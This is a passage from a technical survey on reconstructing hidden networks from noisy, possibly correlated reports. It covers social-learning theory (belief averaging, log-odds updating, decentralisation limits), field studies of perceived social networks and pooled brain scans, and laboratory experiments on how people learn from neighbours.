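$$\frac{n\sigma^2+n(n-1)\rho\sigma^2}{n^2}=\frac{\sigma^2}{n}\big(1+(n-1)\rho\big)$$

so the group is worth $n/(1+(n-1)\rho)$ observers. With $\rho=0.1$, fifty observers are worth about 8.5, and however many more join, the group never reaches 10, because the number tends to $1/\rho$.

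With unequal influence, the variance becomes $\sigma^2\big(\rho+(1-\rho)\sum_i s_i^2\big)$. Shared errors narrow the gap between good and bad communication graphs, as the table of effective numbers shows.

| Correlation between any two agents' errors | 50 agents on a ring | 50 agents in a star, half on oneself | Unlimited number of agents, equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | 3.9 | no limit |
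| 0.01 | 33.6 | 3.8 | 100 |
| 0.1 | 8.5 | 3.0 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 2.0 | 1.6 | 2 |

The correlation determines the squared error but not the wrong-pair rate, which also depends on how the agents come to share mistakes. Suppose again that $\gamma=0.2$ and $\rho=0.1$, with agents who have equal influence and look once each.

Suppose all observers make the same report on one pair in ten, chosen at random, and that report is wrong 20% of the time. On other pairs, their errors are independent. The group then gets about 25 pairs wrong, and extra observers don't reduce this number.

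Suppose instead that all observers share one common source with an error rate of 0.2, and that each observer repeats it 32% of the time and otherwise looks independently. The correlation is still 0.1. When the source is wrong, about 45% of the observers are wrong on average, so the majority is usually right, but often only narrowly. The expected number of pairs the majority gets wrong is about 62 with fifty observers and less than one with a thousand. Rounding can overcome a shared source of error as long as most observers are still right on each pair.

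Equal weights remain the best choice if each agent's variance plus its covariances with the others comes to the same total. Otherwise the best weights depend on all the correlations, and some may be negative. For two observers, the less accurate one should get a negative weight if the correlation is greater than the ratio of the smaller standard deviation to the larger. Razaq and Altafini give an example with variances of 2 and 60 and a covariance of 10. The plain average has a variance of 20.5, which is worse than using the better observer alone. Weights of 1.19 and −0.19 reduce the variance to 0.48. This works because the noisy estimate contains a magnified copy of the better observer's error, so subtracting some of that estimate cancels most of that error.

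In the borderline case, the less accurate observer should get no weight. For example, if an observer only passes on a colleague's report and adds further mistakes, averaging the two reports gives a worse estimate than the colleague's report alone.

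## Theorems on agents that keep observing while they communicate

The theorems so far assume that each agent observes every pair of nodes only once. If agents observe every pair again in each round, with independent errors, a group of any size can become certain of every link, and so can a single agent. The theorems for this case therefore mostly concern how fast agents learn, and agents who could not learn the graph alone.

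### Weighing each report

For a single pair of nodes, the question is whether a link exists. A report's log-likelihood ratio measures how strongly the report favours a link:

$$\lambda(x)=\ln\frac{\Pr(x\mid\text{link})}{\Pr(x\mid\text{no link})}=\begin{cases}+\ln\frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma}&\text{if } x=1\\[4pt]-\ln\frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma}&\text{if } x=0\end{cases}$$

At $\gamma=0.2$, a report of 1 adds 1.39 to the sum and a report of 0 subtracts 1.39. Probabilities of independent reports multiply, so their logarithms add, and the sum contains all the evidence in the reports. If everyone has the same error rate, the sum is positive exactly when the 1s outnumber the 0s, so deciding by its sign is the same as taking a majority vote.

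If error rates differ, more accurate observers get more weight. Q's report, with an error rate of 0.1, has a weight of 2.20, and those of P and R, with error rates of 0.3, have weights of 0.85 each. P and R together reach only 1.69, so Q's report prevails even when both contradict it. If a third colleague with an error rate of 0.3 also contradicted Q, the three together would outweigh Q.

The sum's starting value also accounts for the rarity of links. In the 50-node example, about one pair in eight has a link, so the sum starts at −1.97, and the 1s must outnumber the 0s by at least two to accept a link. With nine reports, that means requiring at least six 1s, which cuts the expected number of wrong pairs from about 24 to about 16.

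In Newman's phone data, a sighting is much stronger evidence than a day without one. The data missed 58% of real links and showed false links between 0.4% of unlinked pairs, so a sighting adds 4.65 to the log-odds of a link and a day without one subtracts 0.54. Only a few pairs in a hundred had a link, so the log-odds start at about −3.3. One sighting in eight Wednesdays adds 0.87 in total, which is too little to make a link more likely than not, but two sightings are enough.

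### Bayes' rule for one's own reports, averaging for the rest

Jadbabaie, Molavi and colleagues (2012), in *Non-Bayesian social learning*, prove the central theorem about the rule that Molavi and Jadbabaie studied. If $\mu_i$ is the probability that agent $i$ gives to the link, the rule is

$$\mu_i(t+1)=a_{ii}\,B\big(\mu_i(t),x_i(t+1)\big)+\sum_{j\neq i}a_{ij}\,\mu_j(t)$$

Here $B$ is the Bayesian update on the agent's own new report, the other terms are the beliefs its neighbours held in the previous round, and the weights $a_{ij}$ sum to 1 for each agent.

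Suppose P, Q and R all have an error rate of 0.2, start with a belief of 0.5 that the link exists, and give half the weight to their own belief when averaging. P sees a link in round one, so Bayes' rule raises its belief to 0.8, and averaging with Q's earlier 0.5 lowers it to 0.65. Q sees no link and ends the round at 0.35. If P sees a link again in round two, Bayes' rule raises its belief to 0.88, and averaging with Q's 0.35 lowers it to 0.62.

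Despite this pull, the beliefs eventually reach the truth. Jadbabaie and colleagues prove that every agent's belief in the true answer tends to 1 under four conditions:

- a chain of listening leads from every agent to every other;
- every agent gives some weight to its own updated belief;
- at least one agent starts by giving the truth a positive probability;
- for each false answer, at least one agent receives signals that can tell it from the truth.

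Each agent's errors must also be independent from one round to the next, although different agents may make the same mistake in the same round. The mean absolute error then falls to zero, whereas raw averaging leaves it at $\gamma$ forever. The difference comes from the Bayesian step, which requires each agent to know its own error rate. An agent that applied Bayes' rule without communicating would also see its error fall to zero, and Jadbabaie and colleagues note that agents with identical signal structures gain nothing from one another in the long run.

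Influence matters much less here than in Golub and Jackson's large societies. Even if the most persuasive agents have the worst information, everyone learns, because new signals keep arriving. But listening has to go both ways. In one example, an agent whose signals reveal the truth at once listens to an agent with useless signals, who doesn't listen back. If the second agent starts by giving the falsehood a probability of 0.5, and the first gives that belief half the weight, the first will always give the falsehood a probability of 0.25, though on its own it would have been certain of the truth after one signal.

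In most models of this kind, each agent's averaging rule is fixed and often the same for all agents, according to *Non-Bayesian Social Learning with Heterogeneous and Time-Varying Aggregation Rules* (2026). Jadbabaie and colleagues warn that if agents instead listen to each other less and less, disagreement may never end.

### Agents who cannot find the answer alone

Communication has a lasting benefit when agents receive different information. In another example from Jadbabaie and colleagues, seven agents in a ring consider the truth and seven false alternatives. Each agent's signals can rule out only one alternative, a different one for each agent. No agent could learn the truth alone, but they all learn it by communicating, even though each hears from only one other agent.

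The same applies to agents who divide up a hidden graph. Suppose 49 agents split its 1,225 pairs of nodes, and each repeatedly observes 25 of them. An agent working alone never learns anything about the other 1,200 pairs. If the agents exchange beliefs and satisfy the four conditions, they all recover the whole graph.

Exchanging beliefs can still lose information that raw reports contain. Suppose two agents' reports always match if one hypothesis is true and always differ if the other is, while each report on its own is a fair coin toss under either hypothesis. The agents could identify the true hypothesis by comparing one report each. If they exchange only beliefs, those beliefs never change, because neither agent's own reports are evidence for either hypothesis.

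### Averaging the logarithms of beliefs

Molavi, Tahbaz-Salehi and Jadbabaie (2016), in *Foundations of non-Bayesian Social Learning*, a working paper published in revised form as *A Theory of Non-Bayesian Social Learning* (2018), ask which rule agents would follow if they departed from Bayesian reasoning in only one respect. The departure is "imperfect recall", which means that agents treat their neighbours' current beliefs as a summary of everything the neighbours know, and ignore how those beliefs arose. Together with three conditions that Bayesian agents generally satisfy, this leads to averaging log-odds, $\ell=\ln\frac{\mu}{1-\mu}$:

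$$\ell_i(t)=\sum_j W_{ij}\,\ell_j(t-1)+\lambda\big(x_i(t)\big)$$

Averaging the beliefs themselves, as DeGroot's rule does, departs from Bayes' rule in a second way. If one agent is at 0.5 and its neighbour at 0.999, an equal average of beliefs gives 0.75, while an equal average of log-odds gives 0.97.

Batista and Costa's revised rule, which adds each new report in full, is equivalent to averaging log-odds. If $S_i$ is an agent's total after $t$ rounds, then $(2S_i-t)\ln\frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma}$ follows the log-odds rule exactly. So rounding their estimates at one half gives the same decisions, even though their agents don't know $\gamma$.

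For agents to be sure of learning the truth, the weights on past log-odds must add up to exactly 1. Molavi and colleagues prove that if they add up to more, agents can become certain of a falsehood, and if they add up to less, agents remain uncertain forever. For example, if a lone agent multiplies its old log-odds by 1.1 in every round, its first observations dominate, and its verdict is never more reliable than one based on about 21 equally weighted observations. With a factor of 0.9, old evidence fades, and the verdict is about as reliable as one based on 19.

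When their errors are fixed, these agents misjudge their own reliability because they count each repeated report as new evidence. A lone observer becomes certain of all its answers, right or wrong, and a group whose members have equal influence becomes certain of the majority's answers.

### How fast the errors disappear

Huang and Wang (2024), in *On the Price of Decentralization in Decentralized Detection*, study how fast the probability of a wrong decision falls. For a lone observer the factor per look approaches

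$$2\sqrt{\gamma(1-\gamma)}$$

which is 0.8 at $\gamma=0.2$. The wrong-pair rates calculated earlier are already close to this pace, falling by about 0.78 per look between nine looks and 25. When agents average log-odds and have equal influence, their factors multiply. Nine agents cut the error probability by a factor approaching $0.8^9\approx0.13$ in every round, and fifty by about 0.000014.

Accurate agents also gain. P, Q and R have error rates of 0.3, 0.1 and 0.3. Their factors are 0.92, 0.6 and 0.92 on their own, and 0.50 together. Q always lost accuracy when the agents averaged raw reports, but it gains here because the log-likelihood ratios give less weight to P's and R's reports.

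The agents' stated beliefs do not reflect this speed, because averaging divides the evidence by the number of agents. If all agents have the same error rate, their log-odds grow on average only as fast as a lone observer's. After ten rounds at $\gamma=0.2$, fifty agents give odds of about 4,000 to 1, although the group's combined evidence supports odds of about $4^{300}$ to 1.

Scala, Carpentiero and colleagues (2026), in *Performance Evaluation of Social Learning*, show that the speed at which beliefs in false answers vanish is useless for ranking learning rules, although some researchers had used it that way. Agents can make their beliefs sharpen as fast as they like by raising every belief to a power and rescaling, but they still make the same decisions and therefore the same mistakes.

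Underconfidence does harm when agents start from a realistic prior. The calculation by Scala and colleagues shows that averaging shrinks the evidence but not the prior. Suppose nine agents all talk to one another, know that one pair in eight has a link, and each make one observation. Even if all nine report a link, the average log-likelihood ratio is only 1.39 against a prior of −1.97, so they reject every link. They can avoid this by multiplying each log-likelihood ratio by nine before they average. Scala and colleagues prove, for normally distributed data, that a mismatch of this kind raises the error probability by a constant factor that never disappears.

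Unequal influence slows learning permanently. In the star of 50 agents who each keep half the weight for themselves, the centre has half the influence, and the long-run factor per round is about 0.44, roughly what four lone observers could achieve by pooling their reports.

Huang and Wang correct the imbalance by having each agent divide its log-likelihood ratios by its own influence weight before sharing them. An agent can estimate that weight without seeing the whole network. Each agent starts with a positive number. In every round, it splits its number among the agents it listens to, in proportion to its trust in them, and adds up the shares it receives to get its new number. The numbers converge to a common multiple of the influence weights, which is sufficient for the method. In simulations of 1,000 random networks with 50 agents, the corrected rule had a lower error probability than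 the original one after 75 rounds.

### The price of distance

Huang and Wang also prove that, after the correction, each agent's error probability is at most a constant factor above that of a centre that receives every report immediately. In *A Fundamental Limit in Decentralized Decision-Making* (September 2026), Carpentiero, Scala and colleagues prove that no method of exchanging information between neighbours can close this gap, which others had often assumed vanishes with time.

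The argument starts from the time that reports take to travel. An agent hears of its neighbours' observations in the round they make them, but an observation made $d+1$ steps away arrives $d$ rounds late. At any time, then, some reports have not yet arrived. With $d_{jk}$ for the delay from agent $j$ to agent $k$, the best possible error probability of agent $k$ eventually exceeds the centre's by the factor

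$$\exp\Big(\sum_j d_{jk}\,E_j\Big)$$

where $E_j$ is the evidence in one observation by agent $j$, as measured by its contribution to the speed of learning. Their theorem requires continuous measurements, but the same count works approximately for 0/1 reports. At $\gamma=0.2$ each missing report multiplies the error probability by about 1/0.8, or 1.25.

If all agents are equally accurate, agent $k$ permanently lags the centre by the average delay with which observations reach it, counting the delay of its own as zero. On a ring of 25 agents who each hear from only one other, this lag is about 11 rounds. The measurements in this example are very noisy, with the two hypotheses a third of a standard deviation apart. The formula gives an error about 31 times the centre's, although Carpentiero and colleagues describe the gap in their plot as about two orders of magnitude.

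Their first example with 50 agents uses a random communication graph in which each agent has about four neighbours. The same approach gives an average lag of about 1.8 rounds and an error about three times the centre's. In such graphs, the lag grows only logarithmically with the number of agents.

In the second example, only five of the 50 agents can tell two of the three hypotheses apart. Carpentiero and colleagues place one of the other agents far from these five experts in one graph and right next to them in another. Its loss is larger when it is far from them, and the predicted error probabilities match those from 10,000 simulated trials. In general, the effect of the distance to another agent is proportional to how informative that agent is.

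The same holds for a pair of nodes that only five agents ever observe. An agent four steps from all five is always three rounds behind on that pair, so it lacks 15 reports and is about 28 times as likely as the centre to be wrong. Its distance from the other agents does not affect its error on this pair.

An agent reaches the limit if everyone forwards every report, labelled with its origin. Agents can also forward the report's likelihoods instead, and then nobody needs to know anyone else's error rate. Averaging log-odds does not reach the limit, because agents overwrite their beliefs and cannot separate new evidence from evidence they have already counted.

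The table shows how much information each agent on a ring of 50 has about every pair of nodes. Each averaging agent gives itself half the weight and shares each new report in the round it makes it. The column for these agents gives the number of equally weighted reports that would make an estimate equally steady.

| Rounds | Lone observer | Averaging log-odds | Forwarding every report | Centre with all reports |
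|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2.7 | 3 | 50 |
| 5 | 5 | 20 | 35 | 250 |
| 20 | 20 | 134 | 440 | 1,000 |
| 300 | 300 | about 6,800 | 14,424 | 15,000 |

At $\gamma=0.2$, 35 reports on each pair give a 95% chance of getting the whole 50-node graph right. The forwarding agents need 5 rounds to reach that chance, the averaging agents need about 8, and the lone observer needs 35.

Whether the remaining gap matters depends on how error is measured. After 300 rounds a forwarding agent is missing only 4% of the reports, so its squared error is almost the same as the centre's, and the difference shrinks to zero over time. Its error probability remains many times larger than the centre's, but by then both are too small to matter for a graph of 1,225 pairs.

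### What fully Bayesian agents achieve

Agents who make perfect use of what they hear don't need to forward individual reports. In *Efficient Bayesian Learning in Social Networks with Gaussian Estimators*, Mossel, Olsman and Tamuz (2016) let each agent make one noisy measurement of a number and then tell its neighbours its best estimate in every round. On any connected graph, all agents reach the plain average of the measurements, which is the best possible estimate, in at most $2ND$ rounds, where $N$ is the number of agents and $D$ is the largest distance between two of them. On trees and certain highly symmetric graphs, they need only $D$ rounds.

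A star is a tree with $D=2$, so 50 Bayesian agents need two rounds to recover everything, while agents who keep half the weight for themselves never do better than about four independent observers. P, Q and R, in a line, show how the method works. After one round P holds the mean of its own report and Q's, and R holds the mean of Q's and its own. Q can add these up and subtract the copy of its own report that it would otherwise count twice:

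$$\tfrac23\cdot\frac{P+Q}{2}+\tfrac23\cdot\frac{Q+R}{2}-\tfrac13 Q=\frac{P+Q+R}{3}$$

The letters stand for the agents' reports. P and R then copy Q's estimate.

To do this, agents must know the whole communication graph, remember all earlier estimates and rely on everyone else to calculate in the same way. Each calculation involves matrices up to the size of the group, which is easy for a computer, but it is hard to imagine people doing this in a conversation. The method also works for 0/1 reports with a common error rate if agents minimise squared error, and rounding the result gives the majority vote.

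### A truth that changes

If the hidden graph changes, old reports lose their value and a lone observer can no longer become certain by looking for longer. It then makes sense to let old evidence fade, which is a flaw when the graph is fixed. A lone observer who multiplies past log-odds by 0.9 each round never has more than about 19 looks' worth of evidence, but nine observers with equal influence could have about 170. A group can therefore have a lasting advantage even when each look has a fresh error.

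Shahrampour, Rakhlin and Jadbabaie calculate this advantage in *Online Learning of Dynamic Parameters in Social Networks* for agents who track a drifting number by averaging with neighbours and moving part of the way towards each new measurement. If they move a tenth of the way, measurement noise adds about 5% of its variance to a lone agent's squared error, and 1% to each agent's in a large group where all agents communicate with each other. The drift adds the same error in both cases. A large star network does no better than no communication, because the weights they use give the centre almost no influence on the outer agents.

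Bayesian agents can do better, but only with the right neighbours. In *Learning from Neighbors about a Changing State*, each neighbour's estimate mixes new information with old, and an agent has to separate the two. In the paper's main example, many media outlets all know yesterday's truth from a shared source, and each has noisy information about today's. If all the outlets give their own information the same weight, averaging any number of them still gives a reader the same mixture of old and new.

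A reader can recover the new truth when outlets differ in quality. Suppose the well-informed outlets' average is 0.8 times the new truth plus 0.2 times the old one, and the other outlets' average weights the two equally. Taking 5/3 of the first average and subtracting 2/3 of the second gives exactly the new truth. The negative weight is essential, but a naive reader who treats the outlets as independent never uses one. This is also why the paper finds that naive averaging is much less efficient when the truth changes, though it can work very well when the truth is fixed.

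## Field data from real networks reported by several observers

In several studies, many observers described the same real network, each with mistakes, and an analyst combined their reports. The observers did not see one another's estimates, so they could not average with neighbours. The data can therefore show how much pooling helps and what real errors look like, but not whether observers who talked to each other would reach the same result. The closest equivalent in the theory is a group whose members have equal influence and average until they agree, because they end up with the plain average that the analyst computes directly.

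These studies also lack a separate record of the true network. The researchers estimate it from the reports themselves, mostly with models that assume the mistakes are independent.

### Employees who describe the whole office

In the 1980s David Krackhardt, who studies organisations, began asking employees about everyone's relationships, not only their own. At one firm that maintained information systems, 33 employees each said whom every colleague would go to for help or advice. One person may consult another without being consulted in return, so the links have a direction and each employee judged 33 × 32 = 1,056 possible links.

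*A Latent Space Model for Cognitive Social Structures Data* (Sosa and Rodríguez, 2017) reports that employees' accounts of their network differed widely, with one employee seeing 27 links and another 430. Many employees also gave themselves more connections than their colleagues gave them.

Krackhardt's consensus rule reduces such data to one network by keeping a link if at least half of the employees report it. Sosa and Rodríguez argue that the result understates how connected people are, because employees tend to have fewer links in the consensus network than the median colleague reports for them. This can happen even when employees agree on how many links someone has, if they disagree about which ones. If all 33 employees believe that Q consults four colleagues, but their lists of four differ widely, no link gets the necessary 17 reports and Q appears to consult nobody.

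Colleagues are also much more likely to miss a real link between two other people than to report one where none exists. Lee and Butts (2018), in *Mutual Assent or Unilateral Nomination?*, found this when they estimated error rates for advice and friendship at this firm and three other organisations. Their model gives each employee separate rates of missed and false links, and separate rates again for the employee's own links and for other people's. If, for illustration, each colleague noticed a real link 40% of the time, only about 12% of real links would get 17 votes out of 33.

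The consensus rule also gives every report the same weight. Sosa and Rodríguez instead assume that each employee has a mental map of the office, on which two people's positions determine how likely they are to be linked. Their model estimates a common map and the probability that each employee sees their own position as their colleagues do. When that probability is low, the model gives the employee's view of their own position little weight.

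Most surveys ask people only about their own links, which gives two reports on each link. Lee and Butts compared two ways of combining them, accepting a link if either person reports it or only if both do. The two rules differ only when the reports disagree. Accepting the link is then right if it exists and wrong if it does not. With $M$ real links, $N$ absent ones, a miss rate $e^-$ and a false-link rate $e^+$, accepting either report is better only if

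$$M\,e^-(1-e^-)>N\,e^+(1-e^+)$$

In a sparse network, $N$ is much larger than $M$, so requiring both reports can be better even if people miss links more often than they invent them. In the 50-node example, requiring both would cut the number of wrong pairs from 245 to about 97, while accepting either would raise it to about 393.

The office data show the same pattern. The table gives the number of wrong links in the four advice networks, compared with the network that Lee and Butts estimated from all the reports. The number of links is calculated from their density estimates. Silicon Systems is the firm with 33 employees.

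| Organisation and number of people | Links in the estimated network | Wrong links, advice-seeker's report only | Wrong links, both must report | Wrong links, either is enough |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High-Tech Managers, 21 | 120 | 124 | 75 | 166 |
| Silicon Systems, 33 | 130 | 141 | 93 | 204 |
| Italian University, 25 | 58 | 58 | 27 | 91 |
| Pacific Distributors, 47 | 556 | 583 | 392 | 693 |

Counting a link only when both reports name it makes a third to a half fewer errors than using a single report, while counting a link when either report names it makes more. The friendship networks give the same ranking. In all four advice networks, taking the advice-seeker's word produces at least as many errors as assuming that nobody asks for advice, because links are rare. These error counts depend on the estimated network being right. The model used to estimate it assumes that employees err independently,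 so any mistake that most of them share would count as the truth.

### Estimating the error rates and the network together

The analyst seldom knows how often observers miss links or invent them. Newman estimates both rates from the same data as the network. The method has three unknown numbers: the probability $\alpha$ that a look at a real link shows it, the probability $\beta$ that a look at an unlinked pair shows a link, and the share $\rho$ of pairs that are linked. If the analyst looks $N$ times at every pair and sees a link between $i$ and $j$ on $E_{ij}$ of those occasions, Bayes' rule gives the odds that the link exists, with $Q_{ij}$ for its probability:

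$$\frac{Q_{ij}}{1-Q_{ij}}=\frac{\rho}{1-\rho}\left(\frac{\alpha}{\beta}\right)^{E_{ij}}\left(\frac{1-\alpha}{1-\beta}\right)^{N-E_{ij}}$$

The calculation starts from random guesses for the three numbers and works out $Q_{ij}$ for every pair. It then uses these probabilities to improve the guesses:

$$\alpha=\frac{\sum E_{ij}Q_{ij}}{N\sum Q_{ij}},\qquad \beta=\frac{\sum E_{ij}(1-Q_{ij})}{N\sum (1-Q_{ij})},\qquad \rho=\text{mean of }Q_{ij}$$

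The new $\alpha$ is the share of looks at probable links that showed a link, with each pair weighted by its $Q$. For example, if the only two candidates were a pair seen linked in four of eight looks with $Q=0.9$ and a pair seen linked in two of eight with $Q=0.5$, the new $\alpha$ would be $(3.6+1)/(8\times1.4)=0.41$. The two steps alternate until the numbers stop changing, a procedure called expectation–maximisation. It can stop at a local optimum, so analysts often run it from several starting points.

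The method can work without the true network because real links and chance sightings produce different numbers of sightings per pair. If all sightings were accidents with the same probability, these numbers would follow a single binomial distribution. In practice, most pairs have none or one, while a small set has many more than chance would produce. The method fits a separate binomial distribution to each set. As Newman points out, this requires observing some pairs at least twice, as does the correction for a single common error rate.

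For the phone records of the 96 students, the method gives $\alpha=0.42$, $\beta=0.004$ and $\rho=0.034$, so about 153 of the 4,560 pairs of students are linked. On an average Wednesday the phones register about 65 of these links, along with about 19 pairs who just happened to be near each other, so 23% of the observed links are false.

### Why one half is the wrong threshold

With these rates, a pair never seen together in eight Wednesdays has a 0.04% chance of being linked. The chance is 7% after one sighting, 93% after two, and above 99.9% after three. The next table gives the expected number of mistakes for different thresholds, assuming Newman's rates are exactly right.

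| Rule for accepting a link | Real links missed, of 153 | False links accepted | Wrong pairs, of 4,560 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One Wednesday, seen | 88 | 19 | 107 |
| Eight Wednesdays, seen at least once | 2 | 149 | 151 |
| Eight Wednesdays, seen at least twice | 13 | 2 | 15 |
| Eight Wednesdays, seen at least four times | 82 | 0 | 82 |
| Eight Wednesdays, seen at least five times | 120 | 0 | 120 |

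So a strict majority of eight days is less accurate than one day's data, and the right threshold leaves about one seventh of the mistakes of a single day. Le and colleagues give a general formula for the threshold. In Newman's notation, the analyst should accept a link if the number of sightings is at least

$$\frac{\ln\frac{1-\rho}{\rho}+N\ln\frac{1-\beta}{1-\alpha}}{\ln\frac{\alpha(1-\beta)}{\beta(1-\alpha)}}$$

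For the phone data, the threshold is 1.5 sightings in eight looks. The first term in the numerator contributes 0.65 of this, an amount that grows as links become rarer and doesn't depend on the number of looks. The second term contributes the remaining 0.85 and grows with every look. If missed and false links were equally likely, the second term would contribute exactly half the number of looks, but the many missed links lower the threshold to far below one half. Over a very long series of Wednesdays, the threshold would approach 11% of the days.

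Suppose the members of a large group each look once with the phones' error rates, then average with nearly equal influence until they agree. Their estimates settle near 0.42 for every real link and near 0.004 for every absent one. Rounding at one half then gives "no link" for every pair, which is wrong for 153 pairs, compared with 107 for a lone observer on a single day. Larger groups do worse because their estimates for real links settle below one half more reliably. A threshold of 0.2 would recover the entire network. The members could find such a threshold without knowing their error rates, because their final estimates would form two separate clusters.

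No threshold can recover more information about the hidden graph than the data contain. *On the reconstruction limits of complex networks* (Murphy, Lizotte and colleagues, 2025) defines this limit as the fraction of the uncertainty about the graph that the observations remove. With Newman's rates, one Wednesday of the phone data removes about 29% of the uncertainty, and eight Wednesdays remove about 90%. If unlinked pairs produced sightings as often as linked ones, the fraction would be zero however many observations were made. The paper also proposes an index that predicts how inaccurate a reconstruction is without using the true graph, but it works only if the analyst's model resembles the process that produced the data.

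### Reporters who are not equally reliable

Newman also analysed friendships at a US high school, where each student listed their friends. Each pair of students therefore gave two reports on whether they were friends, and these often conflicted. In surveys of this kind, only about half of claimed friendships are mutual.

The phone model has one pair of error rates for everybody, but here Newman gives each student their own pair. On average, students named 61% of their real friends and about 1% of the students who were not their friends. Because few pairs of students are friends, about one in three reported friendships did not exist. If every student had the average rates, a friendship reported by only one of the two students would be real about 38% of the time, and one reported by both about 99% of the time. It would then be better to require both reports, as in the offices. With individual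 rates, one report can be enough if it comes from a student whose lists are mostly confirmed.

Part of the miss rate comes from the questionnaire's ten-name limit. Young, Cantwell and Newman (2020), in *Bayesian inference of network structure from unreliable data*, note that this limit also makes errors slightly dependent, since every friend a student names leaves less room for others. Their method neglects this effect.

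Young and colleagues also show that observations can be counts instead of yes-or-no answers. Their data record how often each pair among 13 male dolphins swam close together in a shallow lagoon. The model estimates that linked pairs met about 14.4 times on average and unlinked pairs about 0.6 times. The method generates thousands of networks that fit the data and takes the share containing a given link as that link's probability. Because the two averages are so far apart, most pairs have a probability close to 0 or 1, and the exact threshold for counting a pair as linked hardly matters.

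### Pooling brain scans

A brain scan produces a network in which two regions are linked if their activity is strongly correlated. Le and colleagues treated the scans of 39 people with schizophrenia as noisy copies of one network, and those of 42 healthy people as noisy copies of another. Each network had 264 regions and therefore 34,716 pairs of regions.

After the majority vote, their method sorts the regions into communities, groups with similar patterns of links. For each pair of communities, it estimates the share of real links and the rates of missed and false links, as Newman does. It can then repeat the sorting with the improved network. The number of sightings needed to accept a link therefore depends on which communities it joins. For example, with a miss rate of 20%, a false-link rate of 25% and ten scans, the threshold is six sightings where half the pairs of regions are linked,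 and seven where only one pair in 50 is.

Le and colleagues tested the method on simulated networks of 300 nodes in three communities, where they knew the true links. When the communities were easy to find, the method was nearly as accurate as a calculation that used the true error rates. It also accepted a much smaller share of false links than the majority vote did.

The brain data allow only a weaker test. The researchers must choose how strong a correlation counts as a link, and there is no agreed threshold. The pooled networks' overall properties, such as the average number of links per region, changed less with the threshold under the new method than under majority voting, and were mostly closer to those of the median individual scan. The new method's estimate is therefore more stable, but not necessarily more accurate.

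Hu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Community Detection for Noisy Networks with Covariates*, extend this approach by also using physical properties of each brain region, such as the thickness of the cortex. For 391 participants in an Alzheimer's disease study, they pooled the brain networks of people with the same diagnosis, so differences between individuals count as noise. For 376 healthy young adults, they pooled networks from four scans of each person, which removes only the noise that varies between scans.

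In simulations with 200 nodes, Hu and colleagues ran several older methods on a majority-vote network. When the vote combined four noisy copies, two of these methods became much worse at finding communities as false links increased. With more copies, they worsened much less. The new method did best in every setting, which isn't surprising because the simulated data followed its assumptions. The score measures how well a method recovers communities, not individual links.

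### Mistakes that observers share

In these data, observers clearly miss links at a different rate than they report false ones, and some observers are much more reliable than others. It is much harder to tell whether they make mistakes independently, because most of the methods assume that they do. Le and colleagues call this assumption "important and unlikely to be relaxed", and Hu and colleagues leave dependent noise to future work.

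In the phone data, the assumption can hide false links. Two students who attend the same Wednesday lecture without knowing each other may be close together on all eight days, and Newman's method would then be almost certain that they are linked. The false-positive rate of 0.4% therefore covers only chance encounters, which vary from week to week. The estimated network has a core of about twenty students who are probably nearly all linked to one another. They might be friends or share a timetable, and the sightings alone are not enough to tell which. Data from more Wednesdays would only make the method more certain of a false link, just as more observations do for a lone observer with fixed errors.

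Aguiar and Ugander (2023), in *The latent cognitive structures of social networks*, looked for shared habits of perception in Krackhardt's data on the 21 managers of a high-tech firm. They assume that each manager's perception of the office is a mix of a few patterns, each specifying how likely members of one group are to consult members of another. For example, a manager who believes that people mostly ask for advice within their own department will report many such links, whether or not each one exists.

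Three patterns describe the managers' reports on advice about as well as a separate pattern for each of the 21. The president and two others mainly share the first. A supervisor and two colleagues mainly share the second. The supervisor greatly overestimated his place in the network, claiming that 12 people came to him for advice when only three confirmed it. The other 15 managers mostly share the third.

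If the 15 also make the same mistakes, the formula for correlated errors implies that they are worth far fewer than 15 independent observers. Aguiar and Ugander's results cannot show how many fewer, because two managers with the same pattern can still disagree about a particular link, and the study deliberately doesn't compare anyone's picture with a true network. The statistical test also has little power to detect additional patterns, so there may be more than three.

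Shared patterns of perception can change as people get to know one another. Aguiar and Ugander analysed reports on friendships among 20 students in a six-week leadership class. In the first week, both the friendship groups and the patterns of perception largely followed gender, but by the last week neither did.

They also tested whether members of the same social group see the network in the same way. A model that assumes this was adequate for the managers' friendships and for the students in the last week, but not for the managers' advice network or the students in the first week. Aguiar and Ugander warn against reading much into this test, because their algorithm may miss the best fit. But if friends tend to see the network in the same way, averaging with neighbours would be less useful than pooling everyone's reports, because the colleagues an agent talks to most would be the most likely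 to share its mistakes.

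## Laboratory experiments with people who see their neighbours' estimates

The employees and students in the field studies described their networks without seeing one another's answers. In a laboratory, researchers decide who sees whose answers, and they can check every answer because they know the truth. In some experiments, participants judge which of two possible states is the true one, which is the same task as judging whether a single pair of nodes is linked. In others, they estimate a number, such as a country's population density.

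### Do people average?

Chandrasekhar, Larreguy and Xandri (2020), in *Testing Models of Social Learning on Networks*, ran an experiment with 665 villagers in the Indian state of Karnataka and 350 students at ITAM, a selective university in Mexico City. Participants played in groups of seven, and each had a drawing of the group's communication graph. The experimenters showed them two bags, one with five yellow balls and two blue ones, the other with the colours reversed, and picked one bag at random. Each participant received one private signal, which pointed to the right bag with probability 5/7, and guessed which bag had been picked. In later rounds, participants saw all their neighbours' earlier guesses and guessed again. A game lasted six rounds on average. A participant who relied only on the private signal would be right 71% of the time, and the majority of all seven signals would be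 right 89% of the time.

Participants saw guesses, not probabilities, so averaging with equal weights becomes a majority rule in which each person adopts the most common guess among their own and their neighbours' last guesses. Chandrasekhar and colleagues define a clan as a set of people who each have at least as many contacts inside the set as outside it. If all members of a clan follow the rule, they never change their guesses once they agree, because each member's own guess and those of their contacts in the clan outnumber the guesses from outside.

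The rule makes different predictions from Bayes' rule in several situations. In the first row of the table, averaging predicts 100%.

| Behaviour | Predicted if everyone applies Bayes' rule | Indian villagers | Mexican students |
|---|---|---|---|
| A clan agrees on a wrong guess and keeps it, where Bayesian learners would change | 0% | 94.6% | 30.3% |
| A person fails to copy a neighbour who sees everything they see and more | 0% | 82.9% | 54.5% |
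| A person responds to a neighbour who sees only part of what they see | 0% | 93.1% | 61.4% |
| A person could work out the majority of all signals, but still changes guess with the neighbours | 0% | 94.5% | 60.0% |

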